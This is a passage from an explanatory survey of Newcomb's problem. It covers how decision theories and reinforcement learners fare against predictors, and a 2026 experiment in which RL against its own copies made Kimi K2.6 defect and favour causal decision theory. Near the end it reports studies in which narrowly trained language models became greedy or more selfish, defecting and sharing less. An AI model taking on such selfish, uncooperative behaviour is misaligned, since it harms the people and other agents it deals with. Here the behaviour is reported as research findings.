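The result for theories requires more than an accurate predictor, although Greene says it follows from what it means to call the predictor accurate. The predictor from the previous section that relies on whether someone has studied philosophy could also be 99% accurate. But a randomly assigned lesson would not change what anyone had studied, so the opaque box would be full equally often in both groups, and those who learned to two-box would get $1,000 more on average.

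Greene's treatment of the smoking case suggests that he would accept this. He says that if the smoker's decision theory did affect her condition, she would face a classic Newcomb problem and not a medical one. Under his framework, one should therefore one-box only if the forecast depends on the player's decision theory, and one cannot tell from a record of past choices whether it does. He also excludes predictions made before the agent was born, on the grounds that they would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

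### Is the dispute about expected utility?

Greene concludes that treating Newcomb's problem as a dispute over expected utility is "a needless distraction" for someone who thinks rational choice depends on causes. Such a person can calculate the expected payout given do(theory) instead of do(act). This gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so they can take one box without using any evidential probabilities. Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* also defends one-boxing within causal decision theory, using models of how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its acts.

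Some ordinary one-boxers seem to reason as Greene suggests. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidentialists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was in the box. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT recommends taking both.

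But the diagnosis doesn't fit evidential theorists. Like causal theorists, they evaluate acts, but the two groups disagree about which probabilities to use. If evidential theorists were evaluating decision theories, they would take one box in the transparent version too. So there are two disagreements, one about what to vary and another about whether to count effects or correlations. Greene's correlational experiment presupposes the second disagreement, so his claim holds only among people who already agree that causes are what matter.

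The correlational experiment cannot settle the second disagreement either. Wells points out that an option's "expected return" is its evidential expected value. An argument that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return therefore assumes what causal theorists deny.

Greene's account also differs from Glymour and Meek's proposal that the two sides disagree about whether deciding is an intervention. Stern develops that proposal by arguing that agents should sometimes regard their decisions as interventions, sometimes regard themselves as unable to intervene, and sometimes be unsure whether they can. On Greene's account, everyone could agree about which interventions are possible and still disagree about whether rationality depends on interventions on acts or on theories.

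### What an agent facing the boxes can still change

Causal theorists reply that Greene's second experiment starts too early. An agent standing in front of the boxes can still choose its act, but the forecast already reflects the theory it held when the predictor examined it. Switching to a one-boxing theory at this point would cost it $1,000. Raising children to be one-boxers may be a good idea, they argue, but that doesn't give an agent already facing the boxes a reason to one-box.

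Wells argues that a comparison of winnings tests how well people choose only if they had equal opportunities. In Newcomb's problem they don't, because the predictor gives most one-boxers a full box and most two-boxers an empty one. He contrasts this with a case in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for nothing gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chance of the cheque, so the second group did worse because they chose badly.

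Greene answers that it is odd to regard rationality as a handicap. He thinks that if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the one whose way of deciding tends to do better is more rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, similarly holds that expecting one theory's users to be generally richer is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to favour that theory. In *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, an expert in avoiding shocks keeps putting his fingers into special electrical outlets and getting shocked. He considers children, animals and first-year students irrational, although they avoid shocks by leaving the outlets alone.

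Greene also rejects the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality. It rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever the player's reason for it. A demon that killed everyone who followed CDT would not be evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug would not make the drug ineffective. But Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will do, not to which theory they follow. Greene thinks that a theorist who still wants to evaluate acts should admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. Lewis had said much the same, so the two sides' disagreement on this point does not come from a misunderstanding.

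Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that the agent cannot separate its act from its earlier psychology in the way the causal reply requires. They say that a rational person's mental states cohere over time, much as a golf swing must include a follow-through to be effective. The analogy suggests that leaving the $1,000 is part of being the person whom the predictor rewarded. But a golfer who somehow stopped her arms just after hitting the ball would not spoil the shot. A causal theorist can say that a player who managed to take both boxes after thinking like a one-boxer would likewise keep the million.

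The best individual acts can add up to a bad plan even without a predictor. In a case that Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Accepting any one piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. An experiment on single acts therefore favours accepting every piece, while an experiment on plans favours stopping at some point.

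### When to evaluate a policy

Several philosophers have proposed evaluating a plan or policy, which is broader than a single act but narrower than a decision theory. David Gauthier held that an agent should carry out the acts a plan involves if following that plan had the highest expected utility at some earlier time. Greene observes that this doesn't specify which time matters. The best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the forecast has been made.

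Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out plans it has actually adopted. It one-boxes if it resolved to do so before the forecast, but an agent that first hears of the predictor when it sees the boxes has made no resolution and takes both. Meacham avoids this by having the agent follow the strategy it would have chosen using its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. Greene replies that a causal theorist without evidence would not know whether the forecast had already happened. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the agent gives a probability of more than about 0.001 to the forecast not having happened yet, and it is hard to say what probability an agent without evidence should give.

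Evaluating whole theories doesn't always favour one-boxers either. Wells adds a predictor and a light to his coin-toss case. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so everyone has the same opportunity. The predictor then predicts whether the player will pay the $3,000.

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that the player will take it for nothing, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that the player will pay, the light is off.
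- In the other two cases, a second coin decides whether the light is on.

Players can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose the predictor is perfect. An EDT agent that sees the light on will pay for the box, because paying is evidence that the box holds the cheque. Paying gives it a certain $3,000, while taking the box free has an expected value of $2,667. If the light is off, it will also pay, because it expects to lose $3,667 if it pays and $4,000 if it doesn't. Always paying for the box loses $2,000 on average, so the agent spends $2,000 to avoid the light and takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000 including the fee. A CDT agent ignores the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. An experimenter who varied theories would therefore prefer CDT here but EDT in Newcomb's problem. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

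### Experiments on what an agent believes

Most decision theorists judge a choice by what the agent believed, and it is hard to see how to experiment on a set of beliefs. Greene considers this the largest obstacle to his approach. For example, Nozick's original article describes the player's "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but that confidence implies nothing about actual winnings.

Greene answers with what he calls an *experimental resolution*. The experimenter lists all the agent's beliefs that bear on the decision, including those about probabilities and causal relationships. She then imagines a world where those beliefs are accurate, so that the agent's probabilities match the objective chances, and works out how each act or theory would fare there on average. Greene notes that philosophers already do this whenever they say that one-boxers end up richer.

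The method is hard to apply when an agent's beliefs about the world change as it decides. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city, Damascus or Aleppo, he predicts a traveller will visit. A traveller who leans towards Damascus comes to expect Death there and starts to prefer Aleppo, so the world the experimenter should imagine keeps changing. An experiment on theories is easier. If Death is almost never wrong, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow. Ahmed adds the option of paying $1 to let a coin that Death cannot foresee choose the city. Half of those who pay survive, so a good theory should recommend paying. It is less clear that an experiment on acts supports paying, because going to Damascus after seeing the coin has the same effects as going there without paying, apart from the lost dollar.

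Greene does not think every problem needs a resolution. He says we should use one if it can be constructed, just as we should use probabilities when we know them, even though we need some other rule when we don't.

However, a resolution assumes too much for an agent that wants to learn from data. If the agent wrongly believes that its act determines the forecast, the experimenter has to imagine a world in which it does, and one-boxing wins whichever variable she changes. Greene's method works out the consequences of the agent's causal beliefs, but the agent still needs something like the coin trial to correct them.

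He also writes that in the experiment on acts we would *observe* that everyone who accepts the $1,000 gets that much more than they would have got by refusing. No trial could show this, because nobody can observe what people would have got had they chosen differently. This is why Oesterheld allows that decision theories may be untestable.

### Repeating what has worked

A learner can ignore counterfactuals and choose whichever act has been followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. This procedure is known as the *law of effect*. Oesterheld's 2018 paper, mentioned in the first section, shows that it leads to EDT and calls the proof trivial. The argument can be reconstructed for a learner that keeps an average reward for each act.

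1. For each act *a*, the learner adds up the rewards from the rounds in which it performed *a* and divides by the number of those rounds.
2. Suppose that the learner performs every act in more and more rounds, and that the rewards after *a* come independently from the same probability distribution each time. By the law of large numbers, the average for *a* approaches E(R | a), the expected reward given *a*.
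3. If the rewards are the payouts, E(R | a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), which is EDT's formula for the value of *a*.
4. If one act has the highest value by this formula, its average will eventually be the highest as well, and the learner will choose it.

With the usual predictor, the average payoffs approach $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. After a single round of each act, one-boxing already looks better about 98% of the time. The learner credits the act with the full million because it doesn't model how the money got into the box.

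The proof does not specify how the probabilities P(s | a) arise. If coin flips that the predictor could not foresee had determined the acts, the average payoffs would approach $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, and the same learner would take both boxes. The probabilities also have to stay the same, but they may change if the predictor reads a policy that the learner keeps changing.

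Treating rounds as similar in structure is also an assumption. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and frequent headaches, and smoking itself is harmless. A learner that pools everyone's records will find more headaches among smokers and will abstain. A learner that uses only its own records has the same genes in every round, so it will find headaches no more common after smoking and will keep smoking. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that keeps separate averages for rounds with a full box and rounds with an empty one will learn to take both boxes in both kinds of round. The predictor will then usually leave the box empty. In each of these examples, the learner follows EDT, applied to the rounds it counts as similar.

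It also needs enough rounds, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem chooses once. Clifton and a co-author raise this difficulty for interventions on advanced AI, objecting to reliance on results that assume unlimited chances to try new strategies, because some mistakes are permanent. They add that people cannot directly observe the outcomes they ultimately care about and have to generalise from substitutes. Both problems limit what an agent could do with Oesterheld's proof, though they don't affect the proof itself.

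### Scoring an act after the fact

A causal theorist might try to prevent this by giving the learner a different score. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, models machines that learn from rewards as agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree about how much it has probably won. If the overseer sees the agent's choice but not the money, her best estimate is $990,000 if it took one box and $11,000 if it took both.

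A causal overseer who reports these estimates as scores will encourage one-boxing. To encourage two-boxing, she has to score the acts by their causal expected values, which are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing if half of all forecasts are of one-boxing. She would then give a score of $500,000 to a one-boxing agent that she believes has won nearly twice that. The agent's decision theory makes no difference, because its act causes its score.

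If the overseer sees the money, both kinds of overseer give the same score, so the outcome depends instead on how the agent predicts that score before it acts. An agent that uses E(R | a) takes one box, and an agent that uses E(R | do(a)) takes both. Accurate feedback about winnings therefore does not by itself push an agent towards either theory. The law-of-effect learner becomes evidential because it credits each act with whatever followed it.

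### Selection among types

Evolution can also favour one-boxing, without any individual learning anything. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model two populations, predictors and the people they predict, who meet at random. The predictors can observe a person's type and so predict their choice. One type accounts for its predictability when calculating expected utility, which Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, and takes one box. The other type ignores its predictability and takes both. Given that people are predictable, evolution favours the one-boxing type.

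The effect could be very fast. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a backtracker, the predictor is 99% accurate, and people have offspring in proportion to their winnings. Backtrackers win 90 times as much as others on average, so they would make up about 8% of the next generation and 89% of the one after.

This is close to Greene's experiment on decision theories, with selection in place of the experimenter. The type exists before the forecast and influences it, and Albert and Heiner's causal analysis confirms that the result requires no unusual causal assumptions, such as influence on the past. But it does require predictors that can detect the type. A mutant that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would win $1,000 more than real backtrackers and could spread among them, until looking like a backtracker no longer gave the predictors any information.

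## Learning from rewards by trial and error

Oesterheld's proof that repeating what has worked leads to EDT does not cover a predictor that reads the learner's policy (the probabilities with which it performs each act), because the policy changes as the learner learns. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that, during a trial, picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day, and the results favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and known to drive carefully, other drivers start cutting in front of them, and journeys take much longer than the trial suggested.

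### Values and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct answers. A *value-based* learner keeps a running value for each act, which is its estimate of the reward the act will bring. In a game of separate rounds like Newcomb's problem, it updates the value of the act it has just performed:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

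If one-boxing has a value of 8, the reward is 10, and the learning rate is 0.1, then the new value is 8.2. With a learning rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th try, the value is the average of all the rewards so far.

The learner also needs a rule for turning values into choices. An *ε-greedy* learner performs the act with the highest value except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries something else. A *softmax* learner gives every act some probability, but more to acts with higher values. A setting called the temperature determines how much more. If one-boxing has a value of 5 and two-boxing a value of 10, a softmax learner takes one box 27% of the time at a temperature of 5 and 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1. Programmers usually lower the temperature, or ε, as learning proceeds.

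Both rules make the learner explore, that is, occasionally try acts that currently look worse. They also give it a definite policy at every moment, which a predictor could know without knowing which act the next random number will select.

### A predictor that reads the policy

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, the predictor fills that box with probability *p*. The predictor could do this by running a copy of the learner once and forecasting whatever the copy does.

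Taking one box then yields 10*p* on average, and taking both yields 5 + 10*p*. The learner performs the first act with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so its policy earns

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of one-boxing | One box pays | Two boxes pay | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
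| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, so a learner whose value estimates stay accurate as its policy changes will shift towards two-boxing. Each shift makes the predictor fill the box less often, which lowers the payoff of both acts but leaves the difference between them at 5. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5 a round, although it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

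The learner misses this because it keeps a value for each act but not for each policy. At *p* = 0.9, a learner that tries two boxes finds the opaque box full 90% of the time, because the predictor was responding to a policy of mostly taking one box. As the learner shifts toward taking two boxes, the opaque box is empty more often, but the learner has no record linking this to the change in its policy.

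Exploration here works like the coin trial described earlier, so for a given policy, the average reward after an act equals the average reward when an intervention sets that act.

This is consistent with Oesterheld's result, because an EDT agent that knew its own policy exactly would also take both boxes here. Its act would give it no further evidence about the box's contents. The learned behaviour therefore matches both CDT and EDT combined with the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires.

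### A predictor that foresees the act

The same learner, with the same payoffs, could instead face a predictor that foresees the act itself with accuracy *a*, even when the learner is exploring. One-boxing then yields an average reward of 10*a*. Two-boxing yields 5, plus 10 whenever the predictor is wrong, for an average of 15 − 10*a*. Neither average depends on the learner's policy. The learner now comes to prefer one-boxing if 10*a* is more than 15 − 10*a*, or *a* is above 0.75. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing yields an average of 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1.

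*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) shows the switch in a simulation. The learner controls an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and the payoffs are negative but in the same proportions as those above. The researchers fixed the predictor's accuracy, had ε-greedy learners play 10,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The learners repaired the well when accuracy was high and left it alone when accuracy was low. At an accuracy of about 0.75, a learner using SARSA, a standard update rule, chose more or less at random. One using plain averages followed the calculated threshold more closely.

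A predictor could also mix the two kinds, foreseeing the act in a fraction *s* of rounds and knowing only the policy in the rest. One-boxing then pays 10*s* − 5 more than two-boxing, so the learner comes to prefer one box if *s* is over one-half. With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *s* only has to exceed 1 in 1,000.

A value-based learner therefore comes to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, only if the predictor can foresee none, or almost none, of its exploratory choices. If the predictor does foresee them, the learner takes one box, even when a common cause explains the predictor's accuracy and CDT would recommend taking both.

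Bell and colleagues recognise that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy, and that standard learning theory already covers these cases. They consider their own version more realistic for computer programs, because anyone with a program's source code can work out its probabilities, while the program can still act at least pseudo-randomly. But as in the coin trial, a predictor that also has the random-number generator's seed can foresee the act too.

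### Where learning can stop

Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns the policies a learner can settle on. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every act it uses has the highest expected reward available, given that the learner is following that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy here. One-boxing is not strongly ratifiable because taking both boxes would yield 15 against a predictor that expects one-boxing. A policy that mixes the acts is also ruled out because it sometimes takes one box when taking both would yield 5 more.

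The theorem makes two assumptions about the learner.

1. The learner becomes greedy in the limit, so the probability that it performs an act whose value is clearly below the best approaches zero.
2. The learner's values become accurate in the limit. If its policy settles down, its values approach the true expected rewards under that policy.

If both assumptions hold and the policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy. The learner can't settle on a policy that keeps using an inferior act, because it would eventually assign that act a lower value than another and stop using it. Three common update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and expected SARSA) meet the second assumption if the learner keeps a separate value for each act, tries every act infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The environment must also be *continuous*, which means that a small change in the policy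 has only a small effect on what happens. An environment is not continuous if its predictor forecasts whichever act is more probable, because the forecast changes abruptly at 50%.

Every continuous environment has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but it may have several. Suppose two players win 2 points each if both choose *a*, 1 point each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the other player draws from the same policy as the learner, three policies are ratifiable: always *a*, always *b*, and choosing *a* one-third of the time. The third earns only two-thirds of a point a round on average. A learner that has learned to choose *b* gets nothing when it tries *a*, so it can stay with *b* even though always choosing *a* would earn twice as much.

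If the learner stops exploring, only a weaker result holds. The acts it still uses must have equal expected rewards, but an act it no longer tries might be better. Any policy of always performing the same act, including one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner that found the opaque box full on its first few tries and then stopped exploring could therefore take one box forever without learning what taking both would have paid.

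The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophy. Some decision theorists hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best assuming one has made that decision. In Bell and colleagues' version, the policy is the decision and the random draw selects the act. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability, and the theorem doesn't settle the question, since it describes which policies certain programs can settle on. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is the one with the lowest average reward.

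### Learners that never settle

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city he predicts the traveller will visit. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and death a reward of 0, and let Death read the traveller's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. It is also the best policy, earning 5 a round on average.

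An ε-greedy learner cannot adopt this policy, because it always gives most of the probability to a single act. With ε at 1%, it goes to its favoured city 99% of the time, and Death usually meets it there. Its rare visits to the other city are usually rewarded, so its estimate of that city's value rises until it switches, and then Death switches too. The learner may visit the two cities equally often over the long run, but its choice in each round is predictable, and its average reward is only about 0.2 a round.

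A softmax learner can randomize between acts, and Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus. Meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, the average reward is 10 − 5*x* for Aleppo and 10*x* for Damascus. These are equal when *x* is two-thirds, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. This is again the best policy, with an average reward of about 6.7.

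The researchers set the temperature in round *n* to *n* raised to the power −*c*, so a higher *c* means faster cooling. They counted a run as a success if Aleppo's value was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner that had found the right mixture would value Aleppo at about 6.7, and one that always went there would value it at 5. They did 20,000 runs at each of a range of cooling speeds, and 510,000 at each speed they tested between *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.55, where the graph of the success rate bends sharply. When cooling was slow enough, the learner reliably converged to the right mixture. If the temperature drops too fast, a learner that has some bad luck in Damascus almost stops going there and doesn't find out that Damascus has become the safer city.

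In other problems, even slow cooling doesn't make the learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act game called the Repellor Problem. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with probability one third, but near that policy, the rewards push a softmax learner away from it. They proved that a broad class of learners, including slowly cooling softmax learners, almost surely never converges in this game.

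They suspect that the same happens in a simpler game, though they haven't proved it. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner, and it scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, its favourite move kept changing, and the periods between changes grew longer. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which is the worst in the game, with an average score of −3. A learner that always played rock would draw every round and score 0. Failing to converge loses the learner nearly all the available reward in Death in Damascus, but here it is better than converging.

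Newcomb's problem can also keep a learner from settling on one choice. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates values with plain averages, explores 1% of the time and has so far mostly taken one box. It values one-boxing at about 9.9. Each exploratory two-boxing pays about 15, which eventually raises the estimated value of two-boxing above 9.9. The learner then starts taking both boxes deliberately, and the predictor, which reads the new policy, leaves the opaque box empty. Two-boxing now pays about 5, so its estimated value soon falls below 9.9 and the learner returns to one-boxing.

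These switches can continue indefinitely. The learner takes both boxes about as often while exploring, when it earns 15, as it does deliberately, when it earns 5, so the average reward for two-boxing stays near 10. It takes one box in about 98% of rounds and earns about 9.9 on average. The estimated value of one-boxing stays high because the learner hardly ever tries it during the short periods when the opaque box is empty. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies allow this outcome. They also allow the opposite outcome, in which a learner that has taken both boxes from the start continues to do so because the opaque box is empty whenever it tries one-boxing.

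To learn to choose as CDT recommends, the learner must therefore explore in ways the predictor doesn't foresee, but that isn't enough. Its value estimates for both acts must also reflect its current policy, as they do for a softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly. In the example, the learner keeps taking one box because its estimates are out of date, not because it has learned that its policy influences the predictor.

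### Learning about policies instead of acts

The proofs cover learners that assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues leave for future work learners that build an explicit model of their environment and *policy-gradient* learners, which adjust the probabilities of their acts directly. They also mention learners that estimate a value for each whole policy, which could in principle avoid the problem.

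Standard policy-gradient methods make an act more probable if it earned more than average and less probable if it earned less. At *p* = 0.5 in the version of Newcomb's problem above, one-boxing pays 5 and two-boxing pays 10, so the method lowers *p*, and it continues to do so at every later value. The true slope of the policy's earnings, 5 + 5*p*, is positive. It has two parts:

- With the forecast held fixed, raising *p* swaps two boxes for one, which changes earnings at a rate of −5.
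- The predictor responds to a higher *p* by filling the box more often, which changes earnings at a rate of +10.

Standard methods estimate only the −5. They treat the environment as fixed while they compare acts, much as CDT treats the forecast as fixed.

Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that respond to the policy, such as users who adapt to a recommendation system. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) reports that all earlier work aimed for *performatively stable* policies. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. The usual way to find one is to retrain repeatedly, each time treating the environment produced by the current policy as fixed. In Newcomb's problem this leads to two-boxing, because taking both boxes pays more whatever the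 predictor has done.

Chen and Huang's method instead tries out slightly different policies and compares their total rewards. In Newcomb's problem, it would find that *p* = 0.6 earns 8 and *p* = 0.5 earns 7.5, so it would move towards one-boxing. They prove that it reaches the optimal policy in reasonable computing time if the environment responds smoothly to the policy, the learner visits every state often enough, and the reward includes a bonus for acting randomly that is large compared with the environment's response. The bonus affects which policy is optimal. In the Newcomb example, a bonus with a weight of 5 would make it optimal to take one box only 73% of the time.

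Learning by trial and error amounts to running the previous section's experiment on policies. The learner finds out that its policy affects its winnings, and this effect is also causal.

An agent can also evaluate policies without learning anything. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies by the reward it can expect in the worst case it considers possible. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor reads the policy with some error. The agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they say it has nothing to learn in this setting. Anyone with the same information could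 calculate the 55% threshold by comparing the policies' expected rewards.

### Training a language model against copies of itself

Developers also train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with reinforcement learning, usually by policy-gradient methods. These models can state opinions about decision theory as well as make choices, so researchers can check whether training changes both. A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, describes such an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

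In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. In the experiment, both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 1, and the defector gets 2 in half of the versions and 10 in the rest. The researchers told the model that the other player was another instance of itself with the same prompt. When a lone defector gets 2 and both instances cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 on average, defecting earns 2*p*, and the policy as a whole earns *p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating at any given *p*, but a policy that defects more often earns less. Newcomb's problem has the same structure when the predictor reads the policy.

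The researchers wrote 32 prompts. Some described rivals such as market stalls, fishing boats or mountaineers, and others set abstract tasks such as naming a colour, with warm colours counted as cooperation. At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to a prompt, and the program scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If defecting against a cooperator earns 2, and eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each defector scores 16/15, each cooperator scores −1/15, and the group's average is 0.5. Training then makes answers that beat the average more likely and the rest less likely. With these payoffs, a defector always scores 17/15 more than a cooperator in the same group, however many cooperate. Over 70 steps the model came to defect, and its average score fell.

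The researchers then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training. They also gave it the attitudes section of the DTBench benchmark, which has 130 questions whose answers can favour EDT, CDT, both or neither. Twenty-four answers changed from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and two changed the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had favoured only EDT.

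The model is unlikely to have simply repeated phrases from its training. None of the prompts contained the words "prisoner", "cooperate", "decision theory" or "Newcomb", although the model reliably recognised the type of problem. Also, only three of the 24 changed answers were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven were about predictors and three were about abstract problems.

The model's answers still depended heavily on how a question was worded. Before training, it never described cooperating with a twin as irrational, and afterwards it did so in 18 of 20 trials. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where one-boxing is popular, recommended irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no in all 20 trials both before and after training. A settled change of view would presumably have affected both answers. On another question, which mentioned the forum's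 preference for one-boxing, answers favouring CDT rose from 12% to 25%, so most still favoured EDT.

The researchers emphasise that they designed the training to produce the effect with few resources and cannot estimate how large it would be in the training of commercial models. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more varied tasks, and they think other training might override it. Leading models currently favour alternatives to CDT. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. Under that theory, one chooses the output of one's decision procedure that would have the best results wherever the procedure is used, which means one-boxing. In the online discussion of the note, someone who helped to develop DTBench took such results as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the kind of training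 that favours CDT.

Contributors to that discussion also disagreed about whether the training had gone wrong. One compared the falling scores to brain damage, since training is supposed to raise scores. Others answered that the method improves a policy against opponents that it treats as fixed, and that the trained model was better by this standard. If the program had rewarded each player with the combined score, it would have favoured cooperation. Meyer and colleagues had likewise found that simulated learners in a prisoner's dilemma defected when they received only their own payoffs and cooperated when they received the sum. One contributor also suggested training by making random changes to the model itself. This method compares variants with different probabilities of cooperating, so it might favour the more cooperative ones, as Chen and Huang's method would.

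Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found a similar drift towards defection in more varied games. They trained several open-source models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and on two games about dividing items, one of which let the players exchange messages. Models rewarded only for their own results became greedy in all three games. The researchers then used a method that also counts the other player's gains, with a weight that depends on how well the model itself has been doing. Models trained this way cooperated, but stopped when their opponents were greedy. Whether a model learns to defect in the same game therefore depends on how its designers assign credit.

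### What could explain the change in Kimi's answers

The simplest explanation is that the training rewarded the model's written reasoning together with its choice. Answers that ended in defection often argued that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Training made these arguments, which are the standard ones for CDT, more common. The model could have become more likely to produce them in other discussions without having tested whether they were correct.

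Kimi might instead have become more selfish. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and also became more selfish in other tests, including one where a player decides how much money to share. A generally more selfish model might favour whichever theory it associates with defection. Selfishness explains Kimi's changed answers about predictors less well, because one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem both want the money for themselves.

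EDT can also recommend defecting in these dilemmas. The researchers point out that it recommends cooperating only if the model's choice is strong enough evidence about what its copy will do. Suppose the model thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect on average, but is unsure of its exact probability of cooperating. If *v* is the variance of that probability and a lone defector gets 2, the expected value under EDT is 4*v* for cooperating and 1 − 4*v* for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating only when *v* is more than 0.125. The variance is zero if the model knows its probability exactly, and about 0.083 if it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so EDT recommends defecting in both cases. Several contributors to the discussion thought that functional decision theory would probably recommend defecting in this training setup too.

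None of these explanations requires the model to have discovered a causal structure. Some of the prompts stated that its choice had no direct causal effect on the other player's. The model never encountered a game in which one player's choice could influence the other's, so the rewards could not have taught it to distinguish games with that influence from games without it.

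## Learning a causal model from repeated play

The learners in the previous section tracked each act's payoff but not what caused that payoff. An agent that follows CDT also needs a causal graph, which it could revise as it plays. The researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a game called "predictors exist" to show what can happen to a CDT agent that never revises its graph.

In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. A very accurate predictor forecasts which number the player will say. If the forecast is right, the player loses 1 point and the game continues. If it is wrong, the player gains 3 points and the game ends. A player who leaves keeps their current score.

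Suppose a CDT agent's graph has no arrow from act to forecast. The agent says whichever number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have forecast, so it thinks it has at least an even chance of winning. It calculates that a round is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point, which is better than leaving. It therefore plays and loses, then makes the same calculation again.

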